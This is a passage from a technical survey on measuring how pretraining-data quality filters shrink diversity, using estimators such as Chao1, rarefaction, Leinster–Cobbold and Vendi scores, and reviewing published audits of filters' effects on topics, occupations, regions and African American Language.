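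Rarefaction to equal coverage corrects for this. The auditor reduces the retained set's sample to about 250 documents, at which point it also covers 39 percent and contains 197 categories, correctly half of 394. Chao and Jost prove that if a community consists of two equally large parts that share no species but have the same pattern of abundances, this method always finds it exactly twice as rich as either part. Rarefaction to equal size doesn't guarantee this.

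Their example of beetles at two sites in Osa, Costa Rica, shows how much the choice can matter. The old-growth forest yielded 112 species among 237 beetles, and the second-growth forest yielded 140 among 976. The second-growth site has more species in the raw counts, but among 237 beetles from each site, the old-growth site has 1.6 times as many. At an equal coverage of 65 percent, the old-growth site has 3.6 times as many, because only 56 beetles from the second-growth site are needed to reach that coverage.

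The ratio also depends on the level of coverage (it is 2.6 at 55 percent), so an auditor should state the level and preferably plot the whole curve. The R package iNEXT calculates both kinds of rarefaction for Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2.

Shimadzu (2018), in *On species richness and rarefaction*, argues that neither equal-size nor equal-coverage rarefaction is always better, because they measure different things. He simulated a community of 100 species in which the total number of individuals fell over time. Rarefaction to equal coverage showed a decline in species, while rarefaction to equal size showed no significant trend in 85 percent of the 1,000 runs. Shimadzu recommends equal size for questions about composition alone. For a filter, equal size is suited to estimating how many categories a given number of training documents would contain. Equal coverage is fairer for estimating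 what proportion of the categories the filter removed, but only for categories common enough for the samples to capture.

### Claims that a filter removed a number of concepts

Suppose the auditor in the running example also labels 10,000 documents from the retained set, and 200 of the pool sample's 800 categories don't appear among them. It would be wrong to report that the filter removed 200 concepts.

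Many of them would have been missing from a second sample of the pool too. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, give a formula for the number of new categories that m further documents would add:

f_0 · [ 1 − (1 − f_1 / (n·f_0 + f_1))^m ]

Here f_0 is the estimated number of missing categories, 180 in the example. Another 10,000 documents would add about 88 categories. Two random samples of the same size are interchangeable, so the first sample should also contain about 88 categories that the second lacks. An auditor who compared the two lists would therefore find 88 "lost" concepts without any filter at all. The safest control is to draw that second sample from the pool and label it in the same way. (The formula is reliable only up to two or three times the original sample size, so it can't predict the number of categories in a billion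 documents.)

A category that is absent from a sample may still be in the retained set. If a sample of 10,000 documents contains no examples, the category's share could still be as high as 0.03 percent, or 300,000 documents in a retained set of a billion.

Subtracting one Chao1 estimate from another doesn't bound the number of lost categories, because each estimate is only a lower bound. An exact count requires a label for every document, and even then it includes only categories that the labeller can recognise.

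A sample can still support a claim about the tail's total share. If singletons make up 1.2 percent of the pool's sample and 0.4 percent of an equally large sample from the retained set, then the combined share of categories too rare to appear in such a sample has fallen to about a third of what it was. Some of these categories may have disappeared, or all may have shrunk. To find out what happened to a particular category, the auditor has to look for it directly.

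### Designing the sample

An audit therefore needs two kinds of sample. For coverage and the diversity indices, the auditor should draw documents uniformly at random from the pool and, separately, from the retained set. The retained set needs its own sample because a filter that keeps 1 percent of documents would leave only about 100 of 10,000 drawn from the pool. Chao and Jost suggest sampling until coverage reaches a chosen level. If both samples stop at the same level, the auditor can compare them without discarding any labels.

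If the auditor samples whole websites because they are easier to draw than single pages, the auditor has to count the number of websites on which each category appears. Counting pages would make beekeeping look common if the sample included one forum with 500 posts on it, although they all came from one draw. Under the website count, a singleton would be a category found on only one sampled website. Chao and colleagues describe the equivalent in ecology, where researchers sample traps or plots and record only which species are present in each.

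For named rare groups, a targeted search is far more efficient than random sampling. Suppose a dialect has 1,000 documents in a pool of 100 million. A random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. A keyword search flags 50,000 documents, including 900 of the 1,000. If the auditor reads a random 2,000 of those flagged, about 36 will be in the dialect, just above the minimum of 35. The auditor can then check whether each one is in the retained set, so this part of the audit doesn't need a second sample. Reading about 22,000 flagged documents instead would yield about 400 in the dialect. If the filter kept 40 of those, the 95 percent interval for the retention rate would run from 7.4 to 13.3 percent.

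Often the auditor will read some groups of documents more heavily than others, for example one in five from forums and one in 50 from elsewhere. As in Pinterest's estimates, each document then needs a weight w equal to the inverse of its chance of selection, here 5 or 50. The retention rate is

Σ w (genuine documents that survived) / Σ w (all genuine documents)

The weights can't correct for documents the search never finds. If 10,000 random unflagged documents contain no examples of the dialect, there could still be about 30,000 in the rest of the pool, over 30 times as many as the search found. The retention rate applies only to the kind of text the search can find, so it is worth trying several searches to see whether the rate changes.

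The auditor should also exclude the targeted documents from the singleton counts. Good–Turing and Chao1 rely on every document having the same chance of selection, and a search for rare groups would turn some singletons into categories with dozens of examples.

### False singletons

Both estimates are very sensitive to labelling errors, because a mistake can create a false category. A language model that names topics freely might label one document "apiculture" and others on the same topic "beekeeping". A garbled page might get a label that fits nothing else in the pool.

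In the running example, suppose 50 of the 10,000 labels are errors of this kind, each creating a new singleton. The sample really contains 750 categories, 70 of them singletons, so Chao1 should be 750 + 70²/80, or about 811, instead of 980. An error rate of 0.5% roughly triples the estimated number of missing categories, from 61 to 180.

Microbiologists have the same problem when a sequencing error makes a known organism look like a new one. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) simulated samples in which 10 percent of individuals were misclassified as new species. The number of singletons kept rising as the sample grew, whereas with correct data it eventually fell because more of the rare species appeared a second time. An auditor can plot the number of singletons as labels accumulate.

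Chiu and Chao also estimate the true number of singletons from the categories that appear two, three and four times, which are less likely to be errors:

f_1 = 2·f_2² / (3·f_3) + 2·f_2 · [ f_2 / (3·f_3) − f_3 / (4·f_4) ]

In a dataset of virus sequences from pig faeces, 8,025 of 9,988 sequences were singletons. With f_2 = 605, f_3 = 129 and f_4 = 41, the formula gives 2,831 singletons instead. This correction reduced the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 to 10,261. The estimate for order 2 also fell, from 27,801 to 6,404, so choosing a higher order only partly protects against errors this common.

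The correction can fail when the counts are small. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, a study of how land use affects insects, had to adapt the method because sparse data occasionally gave negative values. The correction also can't remove repeated errors. If a language model mistakenly labels two documents "apiculture", the false category counts towards f_2.

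A classifier with a fixed list of categories makes the opposite mistake, because it assigns every unfamiliar document to a listed category. There may then be no singletons, and in that case estimated coverage will be 100 percent however much the list leaves out.

False singletons can also make a harmless filter look destructive. Suppose the pool's garbled pages produce the 50 false categories above, and the filter removes most of those pages but leaves the mix of real categories unchanged. If the retained set's sample has only ten false categories, its Chao1 estimate is 760 + 80²/80, or 840. The estimate has fallen by 140 although the filter has removed no real categories. The two samples in this example contain only 120 and 80 singletons, few enough for the auditor to read them all before calculating the estimates.

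## Measuring diversity without fixed categories

A Hill number treats every pair of categories as equally different. Beekeeping and honey production therefore raise it as much as beekeeping and tax law, although the first two overlap. Similarity-based measures count overlapping categories as only partly distinct, and some need no categories at all.

### Giving similar categories less credit

In 2012, Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed an index that combines the category shares with a similarity matrix Z. The entry Z_ij is the similarity between categories i and j, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The auditor first calculates how ordinary each category is:

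(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

This is the average similarity between an item from category i and an item drawn at random from the whole dataset. The index of order q is then

D_q = ( Σ p_i · (Zp)_i^(q−1) )^(1/(1−q))

As the order approaches 1, the index approaches Π (Zp)_i^(−p_i). At order 2, it is the reciprocal of the average similarity between two random items. If all different categories have a similarity of 0, (Zp)_i equals p_i and the index is the Hill number. Leinster therefore regards using a Hill number as also choosing a similarity matrix, one that always overestimates diversity if the categories have anything in common.

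Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of texts on beekeeping, honey production and tax law. The first two topics have a similarity of 0.8, and neither resembles the third. The ordinariness of beekeeping is (1 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.6. Honey production has the same value, and tax law has 0.33. At order 1, the index is

0.6^(−1/3) × 0.6^(−1/3) × 0.33^(−1/3) = 2.03

A filter that deletes either honey production or tax law lowers the Hill number from 3 to 2. Deleting honey production lowers the Leinster–Cobbold index only to 2.00, but deleting tax law lowers it to 1.11.

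Someone has to choose the similarity between each pair of topics. One way is to decide how many effective categories an equal mix of the two should count as. If that number is d, Leinster's formula gives a similarity of 2/d − 1, so 1.25 effective categories corresponds to a similarity of 0.6.

Accounting for similarity between species can reverse which of two communities is measured as more diverse. Leinster gives counts for six butterfly species in an Ecuadorian rainforest, with 196 butterflies from the canopy and 82 from the understorey. The order 2 Hill number is 3.7 for the canopy and 3.2 for the understorey. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the values become 2.4 and 2.8. The canopy value falls further because 72 percent of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of one genus.

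### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, compare the items themselves instead of categories. The auditor fills an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair of items, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides it by n. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of this matrix's eigenvalues λ:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i ln λ_i )

An eigenvector is a list of weights that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. With a suitable similarity function, such as the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so the formula can use them in place of category shares. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) proves that the eigenvalues equal the category shares if items in the same category are identical and items in different categories have a similarity of 0. The Vendi score then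 equals the order 1 Hill number.

Take one text on each of the three topics, with the same similarities as before. Dividing K by 3 gives:

| | Beekeeping | Honey | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Honey | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Tax law | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

The weights (1, 1, 0) produce 0.333 + 0.267 = 0.6 in each of the first two rows, so 0.6 is an eigenvalue. It represents what the first two texts share. The weights (1, −1, 0) give 0.333 − 0.267 = 0.067, which represents how they differ, and (0, 0, 1) gives 0.333 for the text on tax law. The score is

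exp(0.306 + 0.181 + 0.366) = 2.35

Deleting the honey text lowers it to 2, and deleting the tax text lowers it to 1.38.

These values differ from the Leinster–Cobbold ones because the two measures use similarity differently. At order 2, for example, Leinster–Cobbold averages the similarities of all pairs, while the Vendi score averages their squares. A similarity of 0.8 counts as only 0.64 in the Vendi score, so an auditor can't compare values from the two measures.

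The plain average can also hide duplicates. When Friedman and Dieng compared 2,500 molecules from each of several generative models, a measure based on average similarity ranked one model among the most diverse, while the Vendi score ranked it last. Most pairs of that model's molecules were dissimilar, but it had also produced clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

### Which orders respond to rare items

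Pasarkar and Dieng replace the category shares in the Hill formula with the eigenvalues, which gives a Vendi score for every order q. Low orders give more weight to small eigenvalues, which should help detect rare items. But small differences between common items also produce small eigenvalues, like the 0.067 above.

At order 0, the score is the number of eigenvalues above zero. The three texts score 3, and would still score 3 if the first two had a similarity of 0.999. Order 0 is therefore nearly useless for real text, where almost every document differs at least slightly from every other.

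Pasarkar and Dieng tested several orders on simulated shapes of the small molecule alanine dipeptide. One shape made up about 1 percent of the simulation. Removing it clearly changed the score at orders 0.5 and 1, but hardly at all at order 0.1 or infinity. They suggest that very low orders can detect a rare class only if the common classes have little internal variation.

Even order 1 barely registers a typical tail category. Friedman and Dieng show that if a dataset has two parts with nothing in common, its score is

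exp(H) × V_1^(p_1) × V_2^(p_2)

where p_1 and p_2 are the parts' shares, V_1 and V_2 are their own Vendi scores, and H is the entropy of the two shares. Suppose a topic makes up 1 percent of a pool and has a score of 10, while everything else has a score of 100. The whole pool scores 103.4, so deleting the topic lowers the score by about 3 percent. If the topic made up only 0.01 percent, deleting it would lower the score by less than 0.1 percent.

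### Noise and spam

Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score and that the score should be used alongside a measure of quality. The same formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 5 percent of a pool consists of garbled pages, and the embedding model places them far from all other text and mostly far from one another, so they score 500 on their own. If the rest again scores 100, the whole pool scores 132. A filter that removed only the garbled pages would appear to remove 24 percent of the diversity.

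Repetitive spam has the opposite effect. If the 5 percent were copies of a single advertisement, the pool would score 97, and removing them would raise the score to 100. Removing junk can therefore hide the loss of good material or look like such a loss, depending on the kind of junk.

Some evidence suggests that the score matches people's idea of diversity when the items make sense. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared the score with human judgments of which sets of research-style proposals were more diverse, and the two agreed 87 percent of the time. But the annotators had also confirmed that every set was coherent, on topic and plausible, and not all text in a web crawl meets those standards.

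### Dialects and the choice of similarity function

Most text embedding models represent meaning, and their developers may want them to ignore how it is expressed. *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (2024), for example, aims to place non-standard text as close as possible to its standard equivalent. This is useful for search, but an audit of dialects needs embeddings that keep the two apart.

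*The Dialect Tax* (2026) measured the problem with a 300-million-parameter embedding model and 429 sentences in standard American English. In the model's embeddings, versions of the sentences in all five dialect conditions were closer to the originals than translations or artificially altered versions were.

Suppose a tenth of the texts on every topic are in a dialect, and the model gives each dialect text a similarity of 0.95 to its standard equivalent. Suppose also that the dialect text's similarity to any other standard text is 0.95 times that of its equivalent. Removing every dialect text then lowers the Vendi score by about 5 percent. If the model had treated the two varieties as unrelated, the score would fall by 28 percent.

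An embedding trained to represent style can reveal differences that a semantic one misses. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. By Vendi score, the models' essays were 6 percent less diverse than the people's with semantic embeddings (83.8 against 89.0) and 52 percent less diverse with style embeddings (1.57 against 3.3). The style model might fail to separate two particular dialects, so an auditor should first try it on matched sentences from both.

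Agreement between embedding models offers only limited reassurance, because they could all miss the same dialect. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) ranked methods of generating ideas by Vendi score, using five embedding models. The average rank correlation with its main model was 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. But all five are general-purpose text embeddings, and one appears to be the model that *The Dialect Tax* tested.

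The scale of the scores also depends on the similarity function, so only scores from the same function are comparable. Friedman and Dieng note that every dataset looks diverse if the function is too sensitive, and none does if it is not sensitive enough.

### Scores that move the wrong way

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show that the Vendi score can fall when items become less similar, although one would expect diversity to rise. They placed three points on a circle and moved one further from both others, and the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. The score fell because similarity was measured by the cosine of the angle between points, which is negative beyond 90 degrees. The score depends on squared similarities in this example, so a similarity of −0.5 counts as much as one of 0.5.

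In a second example, both the order 2 Vendi score and the Leinster–Cobbold index rose when one item became an exact duplicate of another. None of the existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined had all three properties they wanted. They constructed two measures that do, but these take too long to compute for practical use. The reversals in the examples are small, so they are mainly a reason not to read much into a change of 1 or 2 percent.

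Some other measures have done better in tests. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, using sets of 10,000 items and varying the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, or how different the categories were. Graph Entropy, based on a network of distances between items, did best overall. But these sets had at most 50 categories, so the ranking may not hold for a tail with thousands of categories.

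Graph Entropy is also hard to interpret as an amount of diversity. *emb-diversity* applied Graph Entropy and the Vendi score to 1,000 lines of news, then to 1,000 lines drawn from news, scientific abstracts, GitHub and YouTube. The Vendi score rose from 90 to 203, while Graph Entropy rose from 6,898 to 6,902. The Vendi score is therefore much easier for an auditor to use when reporting what proportion of the diversity a filter removed.

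### How many items the score needs

The Vendi score of a sample can keep rising as the sample grows. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) tested this on ImageNet in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*. With cosine similarity and 768-dimensional embeddings, the order 1 score had almost settled by 5,000 images. With a Gaussian similarity function, which falls towards zero as two embeddings get further apart, it was still rising considerably at 20,000. Researchers seldom use larger samples because the time needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the sample size.

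Cosine similarity avoids most of this computation. A 768 × 768 matrix built from the embeddings has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full matrix of pairwise similarities, so the time grows only in proportion to the number of items. But the smaller matrix has at most 768 non-zero eigenvalues, so the score can't exceed 768. A pool with 10,000 unrelated topics can't score higher than one with 768, so this version can't count the topics in a long tail.

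Ospanov and Farnia's solution for the Gaussian function is a truncated score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and adds an equal share of the others' sum to each. With t = 10,000, the score levelled off soon after 10,000 items. This score may be a poor choice for auditing the tail, because rare items mostly affect the small eigenvalues that truncation discards.

Ospanov and Farnia prove that the score converges for any similarity function at order 2 and above, but the guarantee is loose. By their formula, if a sample of 20,000 items has an order 2 score of 100, the true score is between about 32 and 1,900 with 95 percent confidence. In their experiments the score had nearly stopped changing before 10,000 items, so an auditor will learn more by repeating the measurement on several separate samples than by using the formula.

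Order 2 doesn't require eigenvalues either. The auditor can draw random pairs of different items, average their squared similarities and take the reciprocal. For the other orders, the samples from the pool and the retained set must be the same size.

### Diversity measured from gradients

Two texts can look different but change a model in much the same way. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures similarity by gradients. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also improve the model's predictions on the other.

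The G-Vendi measure uses gradients from a small existing model with half a billion parameters. It scales each gradient to length 1, compresses it to 1,024 numbers by random projection, and calculates the order 1 Vendi score of the results.

To test it, Jung and colleagues had a language model write 1.5 million maths problems and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. From these pools they drew 300 training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 items, with different levels of diversity, and trained a model on each. They tested the models on seven unfamiliar benchmarks per task and scored each model by its accuracy relative to the same model trained on the whole pool. The table shows the rank correlation between each diversity measure and this score.

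| Measure | Maths | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Vendi score of text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average dissimilarity of text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Models trained on some sets of 10,000 items with high G-Vendi scores did better on unfamiliar tests than models trained on less diverse sets of 100,000. On tests similar to the training data, size mattered more and diversity less.

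Another experiment separated variety of reasoning from variety of subject. One set of maths problems was generated from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and the other from 100 examples and 10,000 personas. Training on 10,000 items from the first set gave a score of 54.8 on unfamiliar tests, compared with 38.2 for the second. G-Vendi was also higher for the first set, at 63.2 against 51.9. The embedding-based score was lower for the first set, at 22.0 against 24.5, which is the reverse of the order in the test results.

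The choice of small model matters somewhat. Another model trained to follow instructions gave a correlation of 0.91 for maths, but a version without that training gave 0.77.

These correlations may not hold for a preference filter. Jung and colleagues kept quality constant by generating all the data for a task in the same way, whereas a filter changes quality and diversity together. Garbled text could also have unusual gradients and raise G-Vendi. The gradient depends on the exact words the model has to predict, so in principle G-Vendi could detect a dialect that a semantic embedding misses, but Jung and colleagues tested it only on maths and natural language inference.

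### Choosing between categories and similarities

If an auditor can name the groups that matter and label them reliably, counting the examples in each group is better than using a measure without categories. A retention rate shows how much of a group the filter kept, even if the group makes up only 0.01 percent of the pool, whereas removing that group will hardly change a Vendi score. If the labels are reliable but some categories overlap, the Leinster–Cobbold index is a better summary than a Hill number.

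Similarity-based measures are more useful when nobody knows which categories to look for, or when the categories have no clear boundaries. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* gives the example of dialects, which researchers often treat as separate although they blend into one another.

A deletion test shows whether a similarity-based measure can detect a loss that matters. The auditor takes a random sample of the pool, removes every known example of one group, and replaces them with other documents from the pool to keep the sample size the same. If the score changes no more than it does between two random samples, the measure can't detect the loss of that group, and the auditor has to count the group's documents directly.

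## What audits of real filters have found

The published audits measure loss in different ways. Some compare average scores, some count the pages a filter would remove at a chosen cut-off, and others only count how many of a group's pages are in a finished dataset. Most test one filter at a time, so they can't show how much of a group a full pipeline removes. Several found the same losses with quite different filters, while other losses appeared only with a particular choice of good examples.

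### Subjects and kinds of page

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from its published description, using open copies of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked web pages as examples of good text. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The score is the estimated probability that a text is good. In 10,000 opinion pieces, it depended heavily on the subject. Articles entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored about 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points, and writing in the first or second person lowered it by 5.

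The reference text helps explain this. In the open copy of WebText, 1 percent of the web domains supply 75 percent of the documents, and the largest are mainly British and American news sites.

The score had little to do with other standards of good writing. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Across 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign learners, the score's correlation with the examiners' marks was only 0.12, and it depended far more on which question the candidate had answered. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and below the self-published novels in BookCorpus, a common source of training text.

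Lucy and colleagues tested the effect of the reference text directly by training four classifiers that differed only in their examples of good text. They ran the classifiers on the AboutMe pages, which they had grouped into 50 topics. The table shows which topics kept the largest share of their pages when the filter kept only the highest-scoring 10 percent of all pages, and which lost the largest share when it removed only the lowest-scoring 10 percent. If scores did not depend on topic, every figure would be about 10 percent.

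| Examples of good text | Highest retention, keeping the top 10% | Highest removal, dropping the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | News 27%, film 24%, writing 24% | Homes 21%, real estate 18%, cleaning 18% |
| Reddit-linked pages | News 32%, writing 20%, software 20% | Real estate 20%, homes 18%, furniture and jewellery 17% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News 28%, clubs 23%, music 23% | Blogs 21%, furniture and jewellery 20%, homes 19% |
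| Wikipedia | Research 26%, film 25%, music 21% | Cleaning 22%, homes 20%, insurance 16% |

News was the top topic whenever the examples included pages that people had linked to, but it wasn't in the top five when the examples came only from Wikipedia. The Reddit-based classifier kept 43 percent of game developers' pages. Some losses hardly depended on the examples, however. All four classifiers removed pages about homes roughly twice as often as average, and pages by home inspectors two to three times as often.

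Filters built from the same reference corpus can rank topics differently. Lucy and colleagues also scored pages by how predictable they were to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. The resulting topic ranking had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the Wikipedia classifier's ranking, but 0.86 with that of a widely used language detector.

Rules that use no reference corpus also remove some subjects more than others. The Gopher rules, which DeepMind wrote for its 2021 language model Gopher, check a page's length, repetition, symbols and use of common English words. They removed about 28 percent of AboutMe pages overall, but 47 percent of those about women's fashion, 42 percent of those about furniture and jewellery, and only 19 percent of legal ones. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from topics that lost a large share of their pages. They found lists of product names and specifications,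 and sites that had probably relied on pictures and had little ordinary prose left after a crawler discarded the images.

The Gopher rules removed only 19 percent of pages in the blog topic, and the same language detector gave these pages some of its highest scores. But blogs were among the five most removed topics for three of the four classifiers. A pipeline that used both kinds of filter would remove shop pages mainly through the rules and blogs mainly through the classifier.

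QuRating has no reference corpus either, since its scores come from a language model's comparisons of texts. Wettig and colleagues applied it to the AboutMe pages and sampled a tenth of them at a temperature of 2. Sampling by educational value kept 16 percent of pages about research and universities but 6 percent of those about women's fashion. Sampling by each of QuRating's four criteria kept 7 percent of pages from online shops. Some of the texts that scored highest for educational value were about schools but didn't teach anything, so the score may partly measure a page's subject.

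Wettig and colleagues describe their retention rates as slightly more balanced than those of the filters that Lucy and colleagues tested. But they sampled pages by score, whereas Lucy and colleagues ranked pages and kept the top tenth. Ranking made QuRating's imbalances far worse. In the bell-curve model used earlier for car pages, retention rates of 16 and 6 percent under sampling correspond to about 40 and 1 percent under ranking. The better balance therefore probably comes from the sampling rather than from more balanced scores.

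### The writer's background

Gururangan and colleagues also averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and compared them with census and school data. With other factors equal, a newspaper in an entirely urban county scored about 7 percentage points higher than one in an entirely rural county. The score was also 1 point higher for each doubling of local home values and for each 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree.

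These effects are modest individually, but they add up. One school might be in a fully rural county where 20 percent of adults have degrees, and another in a fully urban county where 60 percent do. If the urban school also has four times as many students and nearby homes cost four times as much, the regression predicts that its average score will be about 12 points higher, roughly a third of the gap between articles on the election and articles on food.

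The regression explains only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and it does not control for article topic. Urban newspapers may score higher partly because they publish more about politics. All the schools used the same website template, so the sample leaves out schools with no online newspaper.

Newspapers in counties that voted more heavily Republican in 2016 also tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.33. This is slightly stronger than the correlation with home values (0.27), but it doesn't show that the classifier penalises conservative opinions, because voting is related to the other factors.

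The AboutMe audit found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. This is weaker evidence than the size of the dataset suggests, because the test compares countries, not millions of pages. The dataset also contains only pages that had already passed an English filter. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five quality scores that used a trained model, but the relationship was small.

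Every filter that Lucy and colleagues tested favoured individuals over organisations, although they had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for professional editing. The Gopher rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'. Many organisations are businesses selling products, but every filter except the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites also favoured individuals within the same topic. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and contained fewer of the common words that the Gopher rules check for.

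Differences between occupations are larger. Filtering by QuRating's score for required expertise kept 22 percent of pages by postdoctoral fellows, but 6 percent of pages by quilters, crafters and people who called themselves "mommy". Filtering by the score for facts and trivia kept 6 percent of manicurists' pages. For a role with about 1,000 pages, 6 percent is only slightly below the lowest rate that chance would typically produce. Wettig and colleagues point out that several of these roles are conventionally female. Filtering by educational value kept the smallest share of pages by bands, DJs and drummers.

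Results from other filters match only in part. The classifier based on Wikipedia's citations removed quilters' pages most often, at 25 percent, and the Wikipedia classifier removed about 20 percent of pages by a "mama" or "momma". But when Lucy and colleagues kept only the tenth of pages that the language detector rated most clearly English, 29 percent of pages by a "mummy" remained. Unlike a score for expertise, an English detector probably favors conversational prose.

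### Regions

Pages from Asia score poorly on several filters. CLD2, a language detector, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed another English filter. The gap was smaller for the Gopher rules, which removed 31 percent of East Asian pages and 26 percent of Northern European ones, a ratio of 1.2.

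The two filters may nevertheless cause similar losses. CLD2 removed about 5 percent of all pages. If it removed 5 percent of Northern European pages, it removed 12 percent of East Asian pages, making them 0.93 times as likely to survive as Northern European ones. The equivalent figure for the Gopher rules is also 0.93. The 2.4 ratio between CLD2's removal rates looks more serious because CLD2 removes so few pages overall.

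The share of East Asian pages that quality filtering removes depends on what the scores measure. Filtering by QuRating's scores for writing style or educational value kept 8 percent of these pages, compared with 10 percent for facts and trivia and 11 percent for required expertise. The same judge and scoring model produced all four scores, so only the question put to the judge differed.

These audits use older collections of pages. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) makes it possible to audit newer pages by adding labels for region and cultural topic to FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2. It finds some text for every combination of region and cultural topic, but some regions have more than 100 times as much as others. Because these amounts come from a finished corpus, they don't show which filter, if any, caused the differences. But FineWeb-Edu was selected from FineWeb by an educational-value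 classifier, so an auditor could use the labels to calculate how much of each region's text the classifier keeps.

### Dialect

Deas and colleagues counted texts in African American Language in 12 corpora, using the detector trained on tweets. It flagged 0.18 percent of the documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, 0.03 percent in FineWeb, 0.01 percent in DCLM-Baseline and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu. The educational-value classifier selected FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb, so comparing these two corpora is close to a direct audit of the classifier, and gives a selection ratio of about 0.03.

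The detector's many false positives make this figure unreliable. The native speakers' checks on C4 confirmed about 42 percent of its detections, after weighting by the number of texts in each probability range. Even if only 42 percent of the flagged texts in FineWeb are genuine and all of those in FineWeb-Edu are, the dialect's share would still have fallen about 13-fold. The classifier therefore probably removes most of the dialect, though the loss may be much smaller than the raw counts suggest.

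C4's blocklist had a milder effect on the amount of dialect text, but it also changed which dialect features survived. A missing "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the feature another tool found most often before filtering, but it was far less prominent afterwards.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen scored texts labelled as African American Language lower than texts labelled as White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

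This result is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers chose texts that the detector gave a probability of at least 0.8, the range in which it was least reliable on C4. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, they were mostly comparing the filters' scores for standard English with their scores for search terms and other text mislabelled as dialect. The texts labelled as dialect were also about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that shorter pages score lower on nearly every filter that uses a trained model.

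Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on tweets, hip hop lyrics and interviews with speakers of the dialect, which avoided the detector's errors on web pages. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews highest. Natural speech in the dialect may therefore survive filtering better than lyrics do, but the web contains little of it.

Reward models can also disadvantage a dialect when developers use them to select training data. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models predicted human preferences 4 percent less accurately on average when the texts were in African American Language. They often gave those texts lower rewards, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect.

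A later test, *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern. It gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both varieties, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models showed a significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, they gave higher rewards to the standard English version for problems about algorithms, and to the dialect version for logic and planning. All the effects were small. Instruction tuning reversed one model's preference. When the models scored single words or word fragments out of context, they scored those found only in the dialect texts higher than those found only in the standard ones.

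The two studies test different risks. *The Dialect Tax* changed the wording of the question but not the answer. If a developer generates several answers to each question and keeps the best one, a fixed penalty for the question's dialect wouldn't affect the choice, because every answer would receive the same penalty. It would affect the choice if the developer applied a single cut-off to answers from all questions. The preference for mainstream replies that Mire and colleagues found could affect both methods, because it concerns the answers rather than the questions.

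### Mentions and pictures of people

Filters for harmful text remove mentions of some groups more often than others. Stranisci and colleagues compared two blocklists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist of sexual terms flagged 61.4 percent of those mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men. The gap between transgender and cisgender people was larger. But a blocklist of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people (3.5 percent compared with 5.7 percent).

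Among sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, the same blocklist of sexual terms flagged 99.3 percent, while one of the classifiers flagged 0.4 percent. The first figure therefore doesn't mean that the blocklist removes nearly all mentions of Central Americans.

Two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. But they saw only 500 sentences, which the researchers had chosen to include many disagreements between systems, so the rate for flagged text in general could be quite different.

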